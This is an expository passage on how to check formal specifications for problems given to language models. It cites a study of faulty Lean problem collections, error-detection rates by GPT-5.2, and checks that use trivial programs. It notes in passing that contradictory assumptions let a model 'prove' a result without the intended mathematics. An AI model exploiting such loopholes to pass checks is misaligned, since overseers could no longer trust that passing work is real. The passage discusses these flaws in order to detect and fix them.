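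Language models can write specifications with less human effort, but someone still has to find the mistakes. Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined 13 versions of five collections of Lean problems. Their automatic checks produced 4,833 warnings, and they proved a fault in 398 cases. The formal statement of one problem, about an infinite repeating sequence, included the assumption that no number smaller than N was a period. This assumption should have excluded zero, which counts as a period of every sequence. The assumptions therefore contradicted each other, and a model could prove the conclusion without doing any of the intended mathematics.

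They also tested whether language models could find faults that the automatic checks missed. GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the known errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct, so people would have to sort through many false alarms. Newer models may do better.

Some weak specifications are easy to catch. A designer could try a few trivial programs on each task, such as one that always returns 0, and discard the task if any of them passes. If a correct program is available, wrong outputs like those Huang and colleagues used can test the specification more thoroughly. Neither method can prove that a specification captures everything the designer wants.

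The work of writing a specification matters less when one specification covers many programs. "The total mass is 1" applies to every probabilistic program, so Karwowski and colleagues only had to define it once. For a GPU kernel, the original PyTorch program can serve as the specification. The cowbell problem needs its own specification, as do most programs that people ask language models to write.
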